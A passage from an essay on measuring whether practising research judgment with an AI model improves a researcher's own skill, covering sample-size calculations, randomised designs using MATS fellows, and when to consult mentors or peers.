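Even 90 cases would show only that the model improves her forecasts while she is using it. Her own skill is measured by the first forecast in each case, which she wrote down before asking the model. About 20 of these can reveal a serious fault. If she gave 20 events a probability of 80% and only ten happened, she is almost certainly overconfident, because someone well calibrated would do that badly less than 1% of the time. But she can't tell from the record whether sparring made her better or worse,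 since she would have changed over the year anyway.

### A test of the researcher

A researcher can check whether practising with a model helps by comparing it with practising alone. Each fortnight, she could spend one week judging research plans with a model and the other judging them without it, for the same number of hours, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. On the Monday after each week, she would answer new questions without a model, such as which of two methods did better in a paper she hasn't read, and use only these answers to compare the two kinds of practice.

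Suppose she gets 60% right after weeks without the model, and she wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% after weeks with it. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, the number of answers she needs in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3\right]}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 353$$

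The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracket measures how much right and wrong answers vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the difference she hopes to detect. Halving that difference to five points would raise the required sample size to nearly 1,500.

That is about 350 judgments per condition, or 700 in all. At ten a week, they would take her well over a year, and developers would replace the model several times in that period. She could detect a rise from 60% to 80% with about 80 judgments per condition, but few people improve that much.

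A worse problem with the alternating design is that any lasting skill she gains from a week of sparring will stay with her the next week, when she practises alone. Her scores would then rise in both conditions, and the comparison would show little or no difference, however well sparring worked. Alternating weeks can detect short-lived effects, such as giving up sooner after a week of easy answers, but measuring lasting skill requires comparing different people.

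A training programme could do that. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Suppose it randomly assigned 60 fellows to practise judging plans with a model and 60 to practise for the same number of hours without one. Six unassisted answers from each fellow would give 360 per group. That isn't quite enough, because a fellow who answers one question well tends to answer others well, so six answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of six people. With $m$ answers per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of answers required is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, each fellow would have to answer about 13 questions. At the nine minutes per question that Wen and colleagues' experts took, each fellow would need about two hours.

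MATS has already run a judgment test on more people than this, an optional exercise in which about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The results included a label for applicants flagged for misusing AI tools, which suggests that any unassisted test would need supervision. The questions would also need to be the right difficulty. Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance on the harder pairs, and a test can't detect improvement if everyone is guessing. The final test should come some weeks after practice ends, as Trattner recommends, and both groups should answer the same questions.

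### What to take to a person

A model is most useful for finding faults that a researcher can verify once someone points them out, such as a missing control, an unstated assumption or an overlooked earlier paper. She should ask another person when she is choosing which problem to spend months on, when no experiment will settle the disagreement soon, or when she sees from her log that she keeps rejecting the same kind of objection.

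A good mentor knows things that nobody has written down, including which projects failed and why. A mentor who has watched a researcher over several projects may notice that she always underestimates how long data collection takes, or that she picks problems to suit a method she likes. A model might find such patterns in her log too, but the log leaves out how she works when she isn't typing. The researcher can also look at the mentor's past choices before deciding how much weight to give the mentor's advice.

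Mentors can also disagree sincerely. According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people appointed as devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and their objections may be superficial. The paper adds that a language model playing the role has improved group decisions under the right conditions, though on tasks with answers that people could check. For a question without such answers, such as whether probes are a dead end, a researcher would do better to find someone who really thinks they are.

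She can use the model to save the mentor's time. When researchers judged proposals for Baig and colleagues, some of their disagreements came from misreadings or unfamiliar earlier work, and a model could probably catch these before a meeting. Disagreements about predictions and priorities are worth an hour of a mentor's attention. She might bring a page with her verdict, her probability, and the two or three objections she is least sure she was right to reject.

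Many newcomers have no mentor to consult. About 600 applicants reached the third stage of selection for MATS's empirical projects in that round, several times the number of places in the whole cohort. Two newcomers could still exchange plans, write down their verdicts separately and then discuss them. Neither would have an expert's knowledge, but they could catch each other's misreadings and would have to defend their judgments where they disagreed. A researcher should still write down her own verdict before talking to a peer or mentor, because a confident colleague can sway her as easily as a model can.
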